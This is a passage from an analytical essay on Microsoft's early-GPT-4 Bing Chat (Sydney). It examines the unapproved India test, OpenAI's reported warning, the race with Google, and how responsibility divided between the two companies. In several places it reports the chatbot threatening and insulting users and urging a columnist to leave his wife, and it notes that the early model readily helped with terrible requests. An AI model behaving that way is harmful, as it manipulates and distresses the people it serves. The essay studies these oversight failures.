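Two other summaries of the article differ on Altman's part. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the test to Microsoft and criticises Altman only for keeping it from the directors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch it. In the first version, Microsoft broke a joint rule and Altman kept quiet about it afterwards. In the second, Altman had consented, and the joint board was the only party that both companies had left out. Windows Central's account is closer to the first version, and Mowshowitz, who thought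 that Altman deserved to be dismissed, may have put the point more strongly than Hagey did.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz added names in April 2026 in their New Yorker profile of Altman, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* In the passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, the director is Tasha McCauley. As she left a meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that "it just was kind of completely ignored".

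The employee called the test a breach, so at least some staff at OpenAI thought Microsoft had broken an agreement and did not see the test as ordinary product development.

Farrow and Marantz's wording is less exact on other points. They wrote that Microsoft had released "an early version of ChatGPT" without "completing" a required safety review. They were probably using "ChatGPT" loosely for the model, since ChatGPT itself was OpenAI's product and ran on GPT-3.5 when it came out. Mowshowitz read the passage as being about GPT-4. "Without completing" might mean that the joint board had begun its review and Microsoft released the model before it finished. That would be less serious than never submitting the model, though users would have received an unapproved model either way.

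McCauley and Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, repeated the claim when they testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. They said Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before the joint board approved it. The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had brought them too late, so its verdict does not show whether the testimony was accurate or whether the test broke any rule.

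These four accounts agree on the main point but are not fully independent. Kokotajlo and Hilton both signed the 2024 open letter. McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, is the person in the New Yorker's anecdote and very probably the unnamed director in the Journal's. All the sources came from the OpenAI side, and most had fallen out with its management. McCauley knows firsthand what Altman did not tell her, but she learned of the test from somebody else.

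### Microsoft's denial and its withdrawal

Microsoft's own admission would be stronger evidence than any of these accounts, because the company had no reason to concede the point if it was false. But it is hard to establish exactly what Microsoft admitted and when.

Microsoft issued the denial in June 2024. Platformer reports it only in general terms. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), an Indian newspaper article about the New Yorker's investigation, says Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft was therefore denying the central fact, that the model was GPT-4, and not just defending how it had tested it.

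Madhyamam then reports that Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4 on Bing in India after the New Yorker published its article, which would mean April 2026 or later. This date is doubtful. The newspaper was summarising other people's reporting, and it does not quote the confirmation or say to whom Microsoft gave it. The Journal had already treated the test as fact in March 2025. Quite possibly, Microsoft corrected itself soon after the Times article in 2024 and Madhyamam linked the correction to the wrong publication.

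The same article may contain another mix-up. It says that OpenAI advised against the India test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. That claim closely resembles OpenAI's reported advice to slow down before the public launch in early 2023, and neither Windows Central nor Mowshowitz mentions any such advice about India. If OpenAI did object in 2022, it would be harder to believe that Altman had allowed the test.

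Microsoft's confirmation also covers only part of the allegation. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft conceded it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, but does not report any concession that the joint board had not approved the test, which is what would make it a breach. The claim that the board had not approved it still depends on people from OpenAI. Microsoft's first denial makes their account more credible, because Shaw rejected the former employees' claim about the model, the one point that anybody could later check, and they turned out to be right.

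The error may have been an honest one. Microsoft is a very large company, its spokespeople depend on what product teams tell them, and this team had already overlooked its own users' complaints. But Microsoft had given the same impression since February 2023, when it said the chat feature in India was "based on earlier models". Either its communications staff did not know for at least sixteen months which model the company had released to the public in India, or somebody knew and let the statement stand. Both would be a problem for a safety process that relies on the companies' own records.

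### How much the missing approval mattered

Campbell testified that the model itself did not present a great risk, but she was concerned about the precedent. Companies will need reliable safety procedures when their models are more dangerous, and a company that skips a procedure for a fairly harmless model is getting into a bad habit.

Her first point seems right for the India test. No account describes it harming anyone beyond the insults, and it is uncertain whether GPT-4 wrote those. Nathan Labenz found that the early model would readily help with terrible requests, but he was testing it in private. The trial in India drew so little attention that Microsoft's managers did not know of the complaints.

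Her second point is harder to assess, because the value of a precedent depends on what happens next. A possible objection is that requiring a full review of every limited trial would slow the testing that finds problems, and that Microsoft needed real users to learn how the chatbot behaved. Microsoft made this general argument after the launch. But a trial helps a safety review only if its results reach the reviewers. Users in India were reporting hostile replies in November, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the joint board or OpenAI's directors ever saw those reports. If the board had been involved from the start, Microsoft would at least have had to decide what to measure during the trial and who should receive the results.

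A normal review in 2022 might not have predicted Sydney's behavior. Microsoft described the board's purpose as finding out what a model was capable of, and a model needs very little capability to insult someone. Reviewers checking whether the model would help with weapons or crime could have approved it without ever having a long argument with it. The stronger argument for the review is that it would have given someone from OpenAI a chance to ask how the trial in India had gone.

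Mowshowitz goes further and claims that the test may have had permanent effects on all future AI systems, because accounts of Sydney became part of the text used to train later models. He calls the missing approval "not a trivial oversight" partly for this reason. Later models have had a great deal of writing about Sydney available to them, but nearly all of it dates from after 7 February 2023 and describes conversations in the public preview. The forum thread from India is a tiny part of it and became known only because of the launch. If Sydney did have a lasting effect on later models, the public launch is a far more likely cause than the test in India.

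Hilton's remark that people ignored the breach may be the most important detail for judging the board. A joint board can still work if it is occasionally not consulted, as long as the failure has some consequence. None of the accounts mentions a halt to the test, an inquiry, or a change in the terms on which Microsoft received models. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computers, so any penalty would have been awkward to impose. Microsoft launched Bing Chat to the public a few months after the test.

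### Two other disputes about the same board

Reports about the Deployment Safety Board often mention the India test alongside two other disputes. The three involved different models or features and different accusations, but readers can easily mistake them for a single dispute.

| Dispute | When | What was at issue | Who is accused, and of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in India | 2022 | An early GPT-4 in Bing | Microsoft, of not waiting for the joint board's approval; Altman, of not telling OpenAI's directors |
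| Three additions to GPT-4 | Winter 2022 | Features described as "somewhat controversial" | Altman, of telling the directors that the joint board had approved all three |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | A later, separate version of GPT-4 | Altman, of misreporting legal advice that the model needed no joint review |

The dispute over the three additions also comes from Hagey's article. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved all three, and that director Helen Toner later learned it had approved only one. None of the summaries identifies the additions, so there is no basis for assuming that Bing Chat was among them.

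The third dispute is the one that reports most often confuse with the India case, because Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified for the same trial about whether another model needed to go to the joint board. Hagey's article had described such a disagreement a year earlier and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Windows Central reports a screenshot, apparently from Murati's Slack messages, in which Altman said that the company's legal team thought the model did not need the review. OpenAI's chief lawyer denied giving that advice.

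In the GPT-4 Turbo case, Altman allegedly lied to his own colleagues, and Microsoft had no part in it. Mowshowitz, one of Altman's harsher critics, thought skipping the review was "not crazy" in itself and objected only to the alleged lie about the lawyers. Murati's testimony does not confirm what happened in India, which was a year earlier and concerned a model the public had never seen.

The two later disputes bear on the India test because they suggest that by winter 2022 the joint board was examining individual features and sometimes withholding approval. This makes the former employees' use of the word "approval" more plausible. The disputes also suggest that OpenAI did not always treat the board's decisions as binding or report them accurately, and that it, like Microsoft, sometimes found the review inconvenient.

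### Whether the board cleared the February launch

Nobody has accused Microsoft in comparable detail of launching Bing Chat on 7 February 2023 without the joint board's approval. Microsoft told the British government that the board had reviewed "several frontier models, including GPT-4". Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, so this could mean that the board had cleared the model before the launch.

Microsoft did not date the review, though, and the sentence could apply to at least two versions of GPT-4. Microsoft launched an early version in February, and OpenAI released a more heavily trained one under its own name on 14 March. A review finished in early March would have satisfied the rule for OpenAI's release but come a month too late for Bing. The rule, as Microsoft described it, also required a review before downstream deployment, so an early version in a Microsoft product should have needed its own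 review, or at least a decision that a previous one covered it.

Other statements from Microsoft do not settle the question. Its summit paper does not list a review by the joint board among the steps the company took to manage Bing Chat's risks. In the passage Semafor quotes, Brad Smith credited the work before the launch to Microsoft's own researchers, policy experts and engineers. Neither omission proves much, because the paper describes the board a few pages earlier, and Smith was writing about his own staff.

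Microsoft's separate review of the finished product was also still developing. In October 2023, eight months after the launch, the company wrote that it was "implementing processes" to ensure that its AI Red Team, which is independent of the product groups, consistently tested every high-risk generative product. Microsoft did not say that the launch of Bing Chat had needed approval from anyone outside the product's chain of command.

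Most likely, the joint board considered GPT-4 in some form during the winter, and Microsoft regarded this as sufficient for Bing. The winter dispute over the three additions fits this account, since it shows that the board was working on GPT-4 at about the right time. OpenAI's reported advice to slow down also fits, since OpenAI would hardly have needed to give it informally if the board had been able to delay the product. But this is an inference, and a dated board decision on the version Microsoft put into Bing could easily overturn it.

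## Did OpenAI warn Microsoft that the product was not ready?

OpenAI probably did advise Microsoft to wait, but the evidence is thin. On 13 June 2023, four months after the launch, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed people in reporting that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move more slowly and train the model further before putting it into Bing. Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied the warning in its replies to reporters. Its executives defended the early launch by arguing that some faults appear only when the public uses a product.

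### The Wall Street Journal's account

The Journal reported the warning in a longer article about tension between the two companies, which other outlets covered in pieces such as PYMNTS's *Microsoft and OpenAI Growing Tensions Center on Internal Competition*. Ars Technica wrote one of the fullest summaries, which Hong Kong's computer emergency centre, HKCERT, republished. It quotes the Journal's report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about "the perils of rushing" before the model had more training and suggested that Microsoft "move slower" with Bing.

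Roach reports in *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* that OpenAI was concerned about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. Microsoft already knew about the inaccuracy. It told users at the launch that results might be unreliable, and MIT Technology Review (2023) wrote a week later that errors of this kind surprised "precisely no one" who had followed language models. A warning about bizarre answers would have been more useful, because Microsoft mostly tested for harmful content and attempts to get around the rules.

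"Bizarre," however, could describe anything from nonsense to threatening a student or urging a columnist to leave his wife. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* goes too far in saying that the launch led to exactly what OpenAI had predicted. Nothing in the summaries of the Journal's article suggests that OpenAI foresaw the threats or the declarations of love.

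The claim that OpenAI advised Microsoft to train the model more is plausible. OpenAI's staff had seen how much further training changed the early GPT-4, so they had good reason to tell a partner not to launch without it.

The main weakness of this account is its sources. Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early* notes that they were unnamed, and none of the summaries reveals whether they worked for OpenAI or Microsoft. By June 2023 the product's problems were widely known, and people at OpenAI had an interest in being remembered as the cautious partner. Some Microsoft employees also had grievances over budget cuts to the company's in-house AI work and limited access to OpenAI's models, both of which the same article described.

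The other outlets added no sources of their own on the warning, so their reports do not make it more certain. One sentence in Business Insider's *OpenAI warned Microsoft not to rush the release of its Bing chatbot* (2023) mistakenly has Microsoft warning OpenAI, although the headline and the rest of the article have it the right way round.

Microsoft told TheWrap that it "doesn't comment on rumors or speculation". It told Ars Technica that it had launched the preview partly because half of all web searches go unanswered, and that it released AI tools "with guardrails in place" to get feedback and improve them. Microsoft did not address the warning in either answer. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Ars Technica, TheWrap or Business Insider.

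### What the account leaves out

The summaries don't name the people involved at either company. "OpenAI" could mean Sam Altman, its chief executive, writing to Satya Nadella, or an engineer in one of the joint testing sessions. Engineers routinely tell each other that a model needs more work. An objection from one chief executive to another would have been much more serious, and so would a decision to override it.

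The date of the warning is also vague. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* places it "early this year", and TheWrap also gives the year as 2023. If so, OpenAI gave the warning no more than about five weeks before the launch, around the time the companies announced Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment. Five weeks was too short for the kind of training OpenAI gave its own version, so following the advice would have meant postponing the launch, perhaps until GPT-4's release in March. If OpenAI had raised the problem in the autumn, Microsoft would have had time to address it, and its decision would be harder to defend.

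It is also unclear what form the warning took. It may have been a remark in a meeting that left no record, or a written warning that is still in the companies' files. The Journal used the word "suggested", which describes advice rather than a refusal. No summary covers whether OpenAI could have refused, either by withholding the model or through the joint safety board. By January OpenAI had given Microsoft the model, and Nadella later testified that Microsoft held a licence to use the technology commercially.

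Several outlets wrote that Microsoft "ignored" the warning, but they inferred this only from its decision to launch anyway. Microsoft may have listened, added some safeguards and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

### The race that winter

Microsoft had a strong reason not to wait, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while Microsoft was still building OpenAI's technology into Bing. OpenAI had given Microsoft a few weeks' notice, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023), also summarising the Journal. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would steal the new Bing's "thunder", while others thought Bing could benefit from what the public's use of ChatGPT revealed.

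Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push* describes an argument inside Microsoft for holding off until the company had learned those lessons. The other summaries do not imply a delay, since a team can learn from another product without postponing its own. The Journal wrote that some Microsoft executives also had "misgivings about the timing" of ChatGPT's release. By this account, Microsoft thought ChatGPT's release was too early because of the competition with Bing, while OpenAI thought Bing Chat's was too early because of the state of the model.

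ChatGPT had been public for ten weeks when Bing Chat launched, but it was a poor guide to how Bing Chat would behave. It ran on an older model that OpenAI had trained extensively with human feedback. Users had complained about its invented facts and political bias, but it was not known for threatening them. Microsoft's managers may have been too reassured by ChatGPT if they took it as a preview of their own product.

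Microsoft was also competing with Google, which it had feared for years. Fortune (2024) reported that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Nadella and Bill Gates in a 2019 email that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of rivals' early AI work. He had begun to take it more seriously when he saw language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. TheWrap, citing The Information, reported that by December 2022 Nadella was asking why Microsoft had a research division at all when OpenAI's 250 people were outdoing its 1,500.

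Google was hurrying too. It had declared a "code red" over AI products and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms, according to New York Times reporting cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) in late January. Meta employees were also urging their company to speed up its approvals. Six days before the Bing launch, O'Brien (2023) called the contest a possible "tech battle of the next decade" in the Associated Press article *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*.

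Microsoft had less to lose than Google because Bing was a distant second in search. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* points out that costly AI answers could also reduce Google's profit margins if they became popular. Nadella told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond, and said "I want people to know that we made them dance".

Google responded with its chatbot Bard, but in a promotional video Bard misidentified the satellite that had first photographed a planet outside the solar system. Google's shares fell 9% in a day, a loss of nearly $100 billion in market value (Fortune, 2023). The mistake came to light only after Bing Chat had launched, so it cannot have influenced the launch date, but it did show Microsoft's managers how severely investors could punish a clumsy start. For a few days Microsoft looked more competent than Google, and Mollman (2023),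 writing on 10 February, suggested that the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 had contributed to its lead.

None of this proves that Microsoft chose 7 February because of ChatGPT or Google. Microsoft was working on the product before ChatGPT came out, so the idea was not a reaction to ChatGPT's success, though the timing of the launch may have been. Thurrott suspected that it was, and the Journal's sources attributed the rush partly to the executives' unhappiness about ChatGPT.

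The New York Times reported in April 2023 that Microsoft ethicists and other employees had written documents in 2022 warning that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. It also quoted an email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, called it a "fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product tends to win in the long run.

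The email is better evidence of the mood than the Journal's unnamed sources, because it gives a named executive's own words from the time. But Schillace was writing about generative AI in general, and his email does not show who chose Bing's launch date. The employees' warnings were about what a chatbot might do to public debate, whereas Sydney became famous for quarrelling with its users. Microsoft might therefore have missed the problem even if it had taken every one of these documents seriously.

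### Microsoft's case for launching

Nadella gave his fullest defence in an interview with Steven Levy of WIRED, published the same day as the Journal's article. Windows Central's *OpenAI's GPT-4 helped Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella live a childhood dream* quotes much of it. He said Microsoft had held back "Sydney with GPT-4" at first because building a "safety harness" took a lot of work. But he said the company also knew it could not do all of the alignment (making a model behave as people want) in the laboratory. To align a model with the world, he said, "you have to align it in the world and not in some simulation".

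Nadella was answering a question about calls for a six-month pause in AI development, not about OpenAI's warning. Ars Technica put his answer beside the report of the warning because both appeared on the same day, but he did not tell Levy that he had heard OpenAI's advice and rejected it.

Nadella's account of the safety work is credible, given the filters, instructions and tests that Microsoft had prepared before the launch. But these safeguards did not do the same job as training, and could not give the model a steadier character. According to the Journal, OpenAI wanted the model itself to have more training, while Nadella was describing what Microsoft had built around it. He divided the work the same way elsewhere in the interview, saying of OpenAI, "They do the foundation models, and we do a lot of work around them".

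Two days after the launch, Nadella had set out a different test for when to use AI. He told CBS that companies should begin with areas that people already understand well and where they can take over if something goes wrong (Fortune, 2023). A search engine seems to meet this test, because users can check the sources or close the window. Long personal conversations fit it less well, because a user can stop reading when the chatbot presses him to end his marriage, but nobody at Microsoft could take over the conversation.

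Scott had already argued for learning in public. The day after Roose's long chat with Bing, he called it "exactly the sort of conversation we need to be having" and claimed that such things were "impossible to discover in the lab", according to Mollman (2023) in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft*.

Whether the lab could have found the problem depends on how rare it was. If a kind of conversation goes wrong with probability *p*, a company needs about 3/*p* test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If one in 10,000 goes wrong, that is about 30,000 conversations, and a public preview is a sensible way to get them. If one in ten goes wrong, about 30 are enough, and at two hours each, one tester could finish them in 60 hours, or less than two weeks.

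The failure rate was probably very low for ordinary searches, but it seems to have been much higher for long conversations in which someone challenged the chatbot or asked about its nature. Roose and Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press both ran into trouble quickly. Reporters publish the conversations that go wrong, so theirs are not a fair sample, but it is unlikely that both would have met a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Microsoft also had software that could simulate users, so it could easily have run longer test conversations. Scott was therefore wrong to call the behaviour that alarmed Roose "impossible" to find in testing, though he may be right about failures that depend on unusual users or on events in the news.

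The complaints from India weaken his claim further. The Decoder quotes another user from the same forum thread, who said he had access from the second week of December to the first week of January. The chatbot told him, "You are human, and I am bot", at the end of a list of ways it was right and he was wrong. The Decoder concluded that Microsoft knew about the problem and launched anyway, but the thread is not enough to prove this.

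The better argument for the preview is that it exposed problems quickly. Within a week of the launch, the press was reporting users' complaints, including in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023). The New York Times put Roose's conversation on its front page, as Fortune noted, and ten days after the launch Microsoft capped the length of chats. The Decoder also gives a wider version of the argument, that large AI models can benefit society only if their makers develop them together with society. This is a reason to hold a public trial, but not to admit a million people within weeks or to start without a limit on chat length.

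### What OpenAI and Altman did in public

Altman discussed the new Bing at Microsoft's launch on 7 February, as a photograph published with Mollman's Fortune article shows. If OpenAI had told Microsoft only weeks earlier that the model needed more training, its chief executive still helped present the product to the press. He may have thought the remaining risk was tolerable, or that a public disagreement with the company that financed OpenAI would be worse. The warning may also have come from people below him and never been OpenAI's firm position.

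Altman was more willing to talk about the limits of AI when the product was his own or the danger was distant. In December he had called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" and warned people not to rely on it for anything important. In January he told an audience of venture capitalists that the worst case for AI was "lights-out for all of us", referring to the technology's long-term future.

On 16 February, the day Roose's column appeared, OpenAI published a post about how AI systems should behave. The post was about ChatGPT, though Mollman treated it as part of an effort by both companies to reassure the public. OpenAI was responding to complaints of political bias and offensive answers, and it also released some of its guidelines for human reviewers. It told reviewers not to favour any political group and called any bias that appeared anyway a bug, not a feature. OpenAI partly explained how it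 tuned its own chatbot, but did not say who had tuned Microsoft's.

Mollman reported that OpenAI and Microsoft both gave users' feedback as one reason for releasing the technology. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to everyone, with no waiting list, ten weeks before Microsoft began its more restricted preview. So the two companies probably agreed on testing with the public, but if the Journal was right, they disagreed about whether this particular model was ready.

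### Which claims are well supported

Public statements and dated events show that Microsoft launched an early version of GPT-4 five weeks before OpenAI released its own, and that both companies defended learning from public use. Nadella said he wanted to challenge Google. The published conversations show that the chatbot gave inaccurate and bizarre answers.

Someone at OpenAI probably advised Microsoft to slow down. Such advice would fit what OpenAI's staff knew about the early model, and Microsoft did not deny it when it had the chance. ChatGPT's success probably made Microsoft less willing to wait, and a few dozen long test conversations would probably have exposed the problem.

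The Journal's report is the source for the content of the warning, the few weeks' notice of ChatGPT and the employees' fear for Bing's "thunder". The New York Times reported the ethicists' documents and Schillace's email. It is still unknown who at OpenAI gave the warning, who at Microsoft received it and whether OpenAI could have insisted.

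## Was the division of control to blame?

The division of control probably made Sydney harder to prevent and certainly made it harder to explain, but a single company can also produce a failure of this kind. OpenAI in April 2025 and xAI in July 2025 each released a badly behaved chatbot while controlling every part of it. Microsoft also controlled enough of Bing Chat to have avoided most of the trouble without OpenAI's help.

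### Four meanings of "responsible"

Someone who calls a company responsible for Sydney may mean that it caused the behaviour, could have foreseen it, could have prevented or stopped it, or had to answer for it afterwards. One of these may be true without the others. For example, a company may cause a fault that nobody could have foreseen, or that only another company can stop. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar separation for AI systems with several makers, allocating responsibility by each one's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity".

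*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) treats accountability as an arrangement in which one party explains its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. A company's blog post does not meet that standard, because the company decides what to include and readers cannot make it disclose more.

| Question | OpenAI | Microsoft |
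|---|---|---|
| Who caused the behaviour? | Trained the early GPT-4, which tended to mirror users; did an unknown share of the tuning | Wrote the prompt, supplied the search results and set no limit on chat length; did an unknown share of the tuning |
| Who could have foreseen it? | Its staff had seen the untuned model mirror users and suggest manipulative behaviour | Had tested the model since the summer of 2022, and had complaints from India on its own forum |
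| Who could have prevented or stopped it? | Could have withheld the model or trained it further before sharing it; later it could advise, and perhaps object through the joint safety board | Could have delayed the launch, limited chats, admitted fewer people or closed the preview |
| Who answered for it afterwards? | Explained how it trained ChatGPT, but not the Bing model | Gave interviews, published explanations and changed the product, but released no rate of hostile replies and no training record |

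The two companies share responsibility for the first two rows, in proportions that depend on who tuned the model and how much OpenAI passed on. Responsibility for the third row falls mostly on Microsoft, which could have acted on any day before or after the launch, while OpenAI's best chance to prevent the problem came months before it.

### The case against Microsoft

Those who hold Microsoft mainly responsible point out that it chose the launch date, the prompt and who could use the chatbot. It could have capped the length of conversations from the start, or limited the preview to a few thousand people for a month, even without knowing why the model misbehaved.

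Microsoft also had the most to gain. In Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*, Ben Thompson wrote that Microsoft was "fronting all of the money" and seemed likely to get nearly all of the upside. Many people think that whoever stands to profit from a risk should bear the consequences when it goes wrong.

Many engineers would also place the responsibility with Microsoft. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees believed that control over a system's effects grows as the system gets closer to a particular use. An engineer who prepared translation software for others to build on said that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Widder and Nafus object that this view lets people early in the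 chain ignore what they have contributed, but they would presumably not excuse the company at the end of the chain.

In Microsoft's defence, it had not made the underlying model, and no company had yet given the public a chatbot that combined a model this capable with live search. That novelty excuses Microsoft for not predicting that the chatbot would tell a columnist to leave his wife, but not for launching without a limit on chat length, because a company that cannot predict how its product will behave has more reason to start small.

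Microsoft's role in developing the chatbot weakens the related defence that it had to take the model as it came. Specialists from both companies had tested the raw model together. If Mikhail Parakhin's recollection is right, his team had also deliberately worked to make the chatbot's personality slightly edgy.

### The case against OpenAI

OpenAI knew the model better than anyone. Its staff had seen how the early GPT-4 behaved and spent about six months correcting it before OpenAI sold it under its own name. On this view, OpenAI should not have let a partner release a less finished version to the public, and it shares the blame, as a manufacturer would if it knew a part was defective and another company sold the machine.

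Cobbe and colleagues give a general reason to look at the maker of the model. A fault in a shared AI service passes into every application that uses it. The company running the application may notice only when it behaves unexpectedly, and then struggle to trace the fault. Cobbe and colleagues argue that rules placing all the duties on that company can shield the one that controlled the model's production and earned money from it.

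The comparison with a manufacturer has limits, though. OpenAI shared the model in the summer of 2022, probably long before anyone had settled on a February launch. Giving a partner early access for development is ordinary practice and is different from approving a release. Microsoft was also one of the world's largest software companies, with its own research division and testers. OpenAI reportedly told Microsoft that the model needed more training.

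The warning would count for more if OpenAI had not promoted the product in public. Sam Altman appeared at the launch and, with Kevin Scott, gave Thompson an interview that came out the next day. In it, Altman called Google's search engine "lethargic" (Taylor, 2023, *ChatGPT creator aims jab at 'lethargic' Google*). People deciding whether to join the waiting list saw this promotion but could not have known about the private advice to slow down.

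OpenAI also had some bargaining power that winter, because Microsoft wanted its models enough to commit billions of dollars. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computers, and may have judged a serious dispute over a search engine too risky. That would explain why OpenAI did not insist, but it would not show that OpenAI was unable to.

### What OpenAI thought a developer should decide

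OpenAI published its own view of who should control a chatbot's behaviour on 16 February 2023, while Sydney was in the news. It proposed to divide the decisions in three:

- Default behaviour, meaning how the system acts before anyone customises it, was for OpenAI to improve through research and engineering.
- Users could then define the system's values "within broad bounds", even if this led to output that OpenAI itself strongly disagreed with.
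- The public should have a say in the defaults and in the outer limits, because a company that tried to settle them all alone would break a promise in its charter to "avoid undue concentration of power".

By this scheme, the quarrel about *Avatar* was a failure of default behaviour, because the user had not customised anything and only wanted to see a film. If the developer is responsible for the default, then by this scheme OpenAI was to blame.

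But OpenAI was describing ChatGPT, which it trained, ran and offered to the public itself. The scheme's role of user does not fit a company that builds the model into its own product. Microsoft wrote the standing instructions for Bing's chats with a million people and may have trained the model further, so it was partly responsible for the default behavior those people saw. The scheme assigned no duties to a company in Microsoft's position.

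Someone also has to be able to enforce the outer limits. OpenAI could do that in ChatGPT by changing the model or the filters. Once Microsoft was adapting the model under licence for its own product, OpenAI would have needed a contract term or a decision by the joint safety board, and no published account describes it using either to limit Bing Chat. OpenAI's statement that companies "must be accountable for producing policies that stand up to scrutiny" is reasonable, but that month it was unclear whose policy governed Bing.

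### The gap between the two companies

A third view is that the arrangement was more to blame than either company. On this view, OpenAI understood the model and Microsoft controlled the launch, so neither had both the knowledge and the power to get it right.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes three ways a risk can go unaddressed when several companies are involved, and each has some counterpart in this case. Companies may withhold what they know about risks, most likely for commercial reasons. Gwern thought that OpenAI and Microsoft, as wary allies, shared as little as they could. A company may also not know that it has created a risk, and Microsoft's managers apparently did not know after the complaints from India. Or the risk may arise only when the parts work together. Bing Chat combined a model that tended to mirror its users with a prompt full of secrets and a search engine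 that could fetch news stories about the chatbot, and testing the model alone could not have covered that combination.

Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what each company can know the "accountability horizon". A company can usually see whom it deals with directly, and perhaps one step further. The maker of a model does not know all the ways its customers will use it, and the customers know little about how the maker trained it, so often no company knows enough to assess the risk of the finished product. They add that testing the parts separately may not help much, because the testers may have had different dangers in mind.

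The point about testing fits Bing Chat well, since the published tests mostly covered dangerous requests, not quarrels. The horizon fits less well because the chain was so short. Cobbe and colleagues have in mind a provider with many customers whom it barely knows, whereas OpenAI knew who its customer was and, at least by the autumn of 2022, could easily have found out what the model was for.

Cobbe and colleagues' analysis of power needs adjusting too. They argue that the company that depends less on the other has the upper hand, and that this is usually the provider, since it can impose standard terms on small customers. But Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and only supplier of cloud computing as well as its customer. Cobbe and colleagues mention this relationship, but as an example of a large cloud company strengthening its position. They go too far in writing that OpenAI's commercial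 services were available only through Azure, since the January 2023 agreement let both companies sell the technology. Microsoft depended on OpenAI as well, but by February it already had the model, so it was in a better position to ignore advice.

Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new research, summarises the paper as challenging the assumption that some company always has the power to control a system's inputs, structure or outputs. One company did have that power over Bing Chat, at least over its inputs and outputs. Cobbe and colleagues accept that a single organisation may still be the right one to hold to account. Their framework is more useful for dividing the blame than for arguing that nobody can be blamed.

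Widder and Nafus trace their interviewees' attitudes toward responsibility to modularity, the efficient practice of building software from separate parts so that the people working on one part can ignore the inside of the others. The interviewees readily acknowledged possible harms but almost always considered addressing them somebody else's job, usually outside their own team. Widder and Nafus call this a "dislocated" sense of accountability. A researcher who improved general training methods compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels. Another interviewee, whose company sold virtual-reality software, worried that the company had put its "foundation on sand" by depending on a platform that Facebook owned.

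In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder uses OpenAI as the example of a company disowning a problem. OpenAI had denied responsibility for the pay and conditions of the workers who labelled disturbing text for ChatGPT, on the grounds that a subcontractor employed them.

The Sydney episode shows signs of the same habit. OpenAI wrote about how chatbots should behave without mentioning Bing Chat, which was then in the headlines. Widder and Nafus also found that ethical concerns get attention when they fit into a separate package of work, as narrow questions of bias and privacy do. Microsoft's filters were packages of this kind, with categories such as violence and hate speech, but no category covered the chatbot's temperament.

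The concept fits poorly in other respects. Widder and Nafus mostly studied people at a distance from the final product, and they left out the largest companies, which build and deploy their own systems. Nobody has published similar interviews with the engineers who built Bing Chat, and a company's public statements are a poor guide to what its engineers thought their job was. Microsoft also took on the repairs itself rather than treating the chatbot's behaviour as OpenAI's problem.

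*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), which examines AI supply chains through the people they affect, warns of a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company can plausibly blame another. In February 2023, neither company blamed the other on the record, and if anyone did so it was the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources four months later. Microsoft instead put some of the blame on its users.

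A larger difficulty for the third position is that some of OpenAI's knowledge probably did reach Microsoft. If the Journal was right, OpenAI told Microsoft that the model was not ready, and Microsoft launched it anyway. The problem would then have been that Microsoft did not have to follow OpenAI's advice, and Microsoft could have solved it by choosing to follow that advice.

Dividing control between two companies can make a product safer. Suppose Microsoft's tests and OpenAI's tests each had an even chance of missing the fault. If the tests were independent and either company could stop the launch, the fault would reach the public only when both missed it, or one time in four. If OpenAI could only give advice that Microsoft was free to ignore, the chance could still be one in two. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both companies looked for the same kinds of danger and would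 often have missed the same things. The gain also depends on OpenAI having the power to stop a launch, and it remains unclear whether the joint safety board gave it that power.

### Two failures inside a single company

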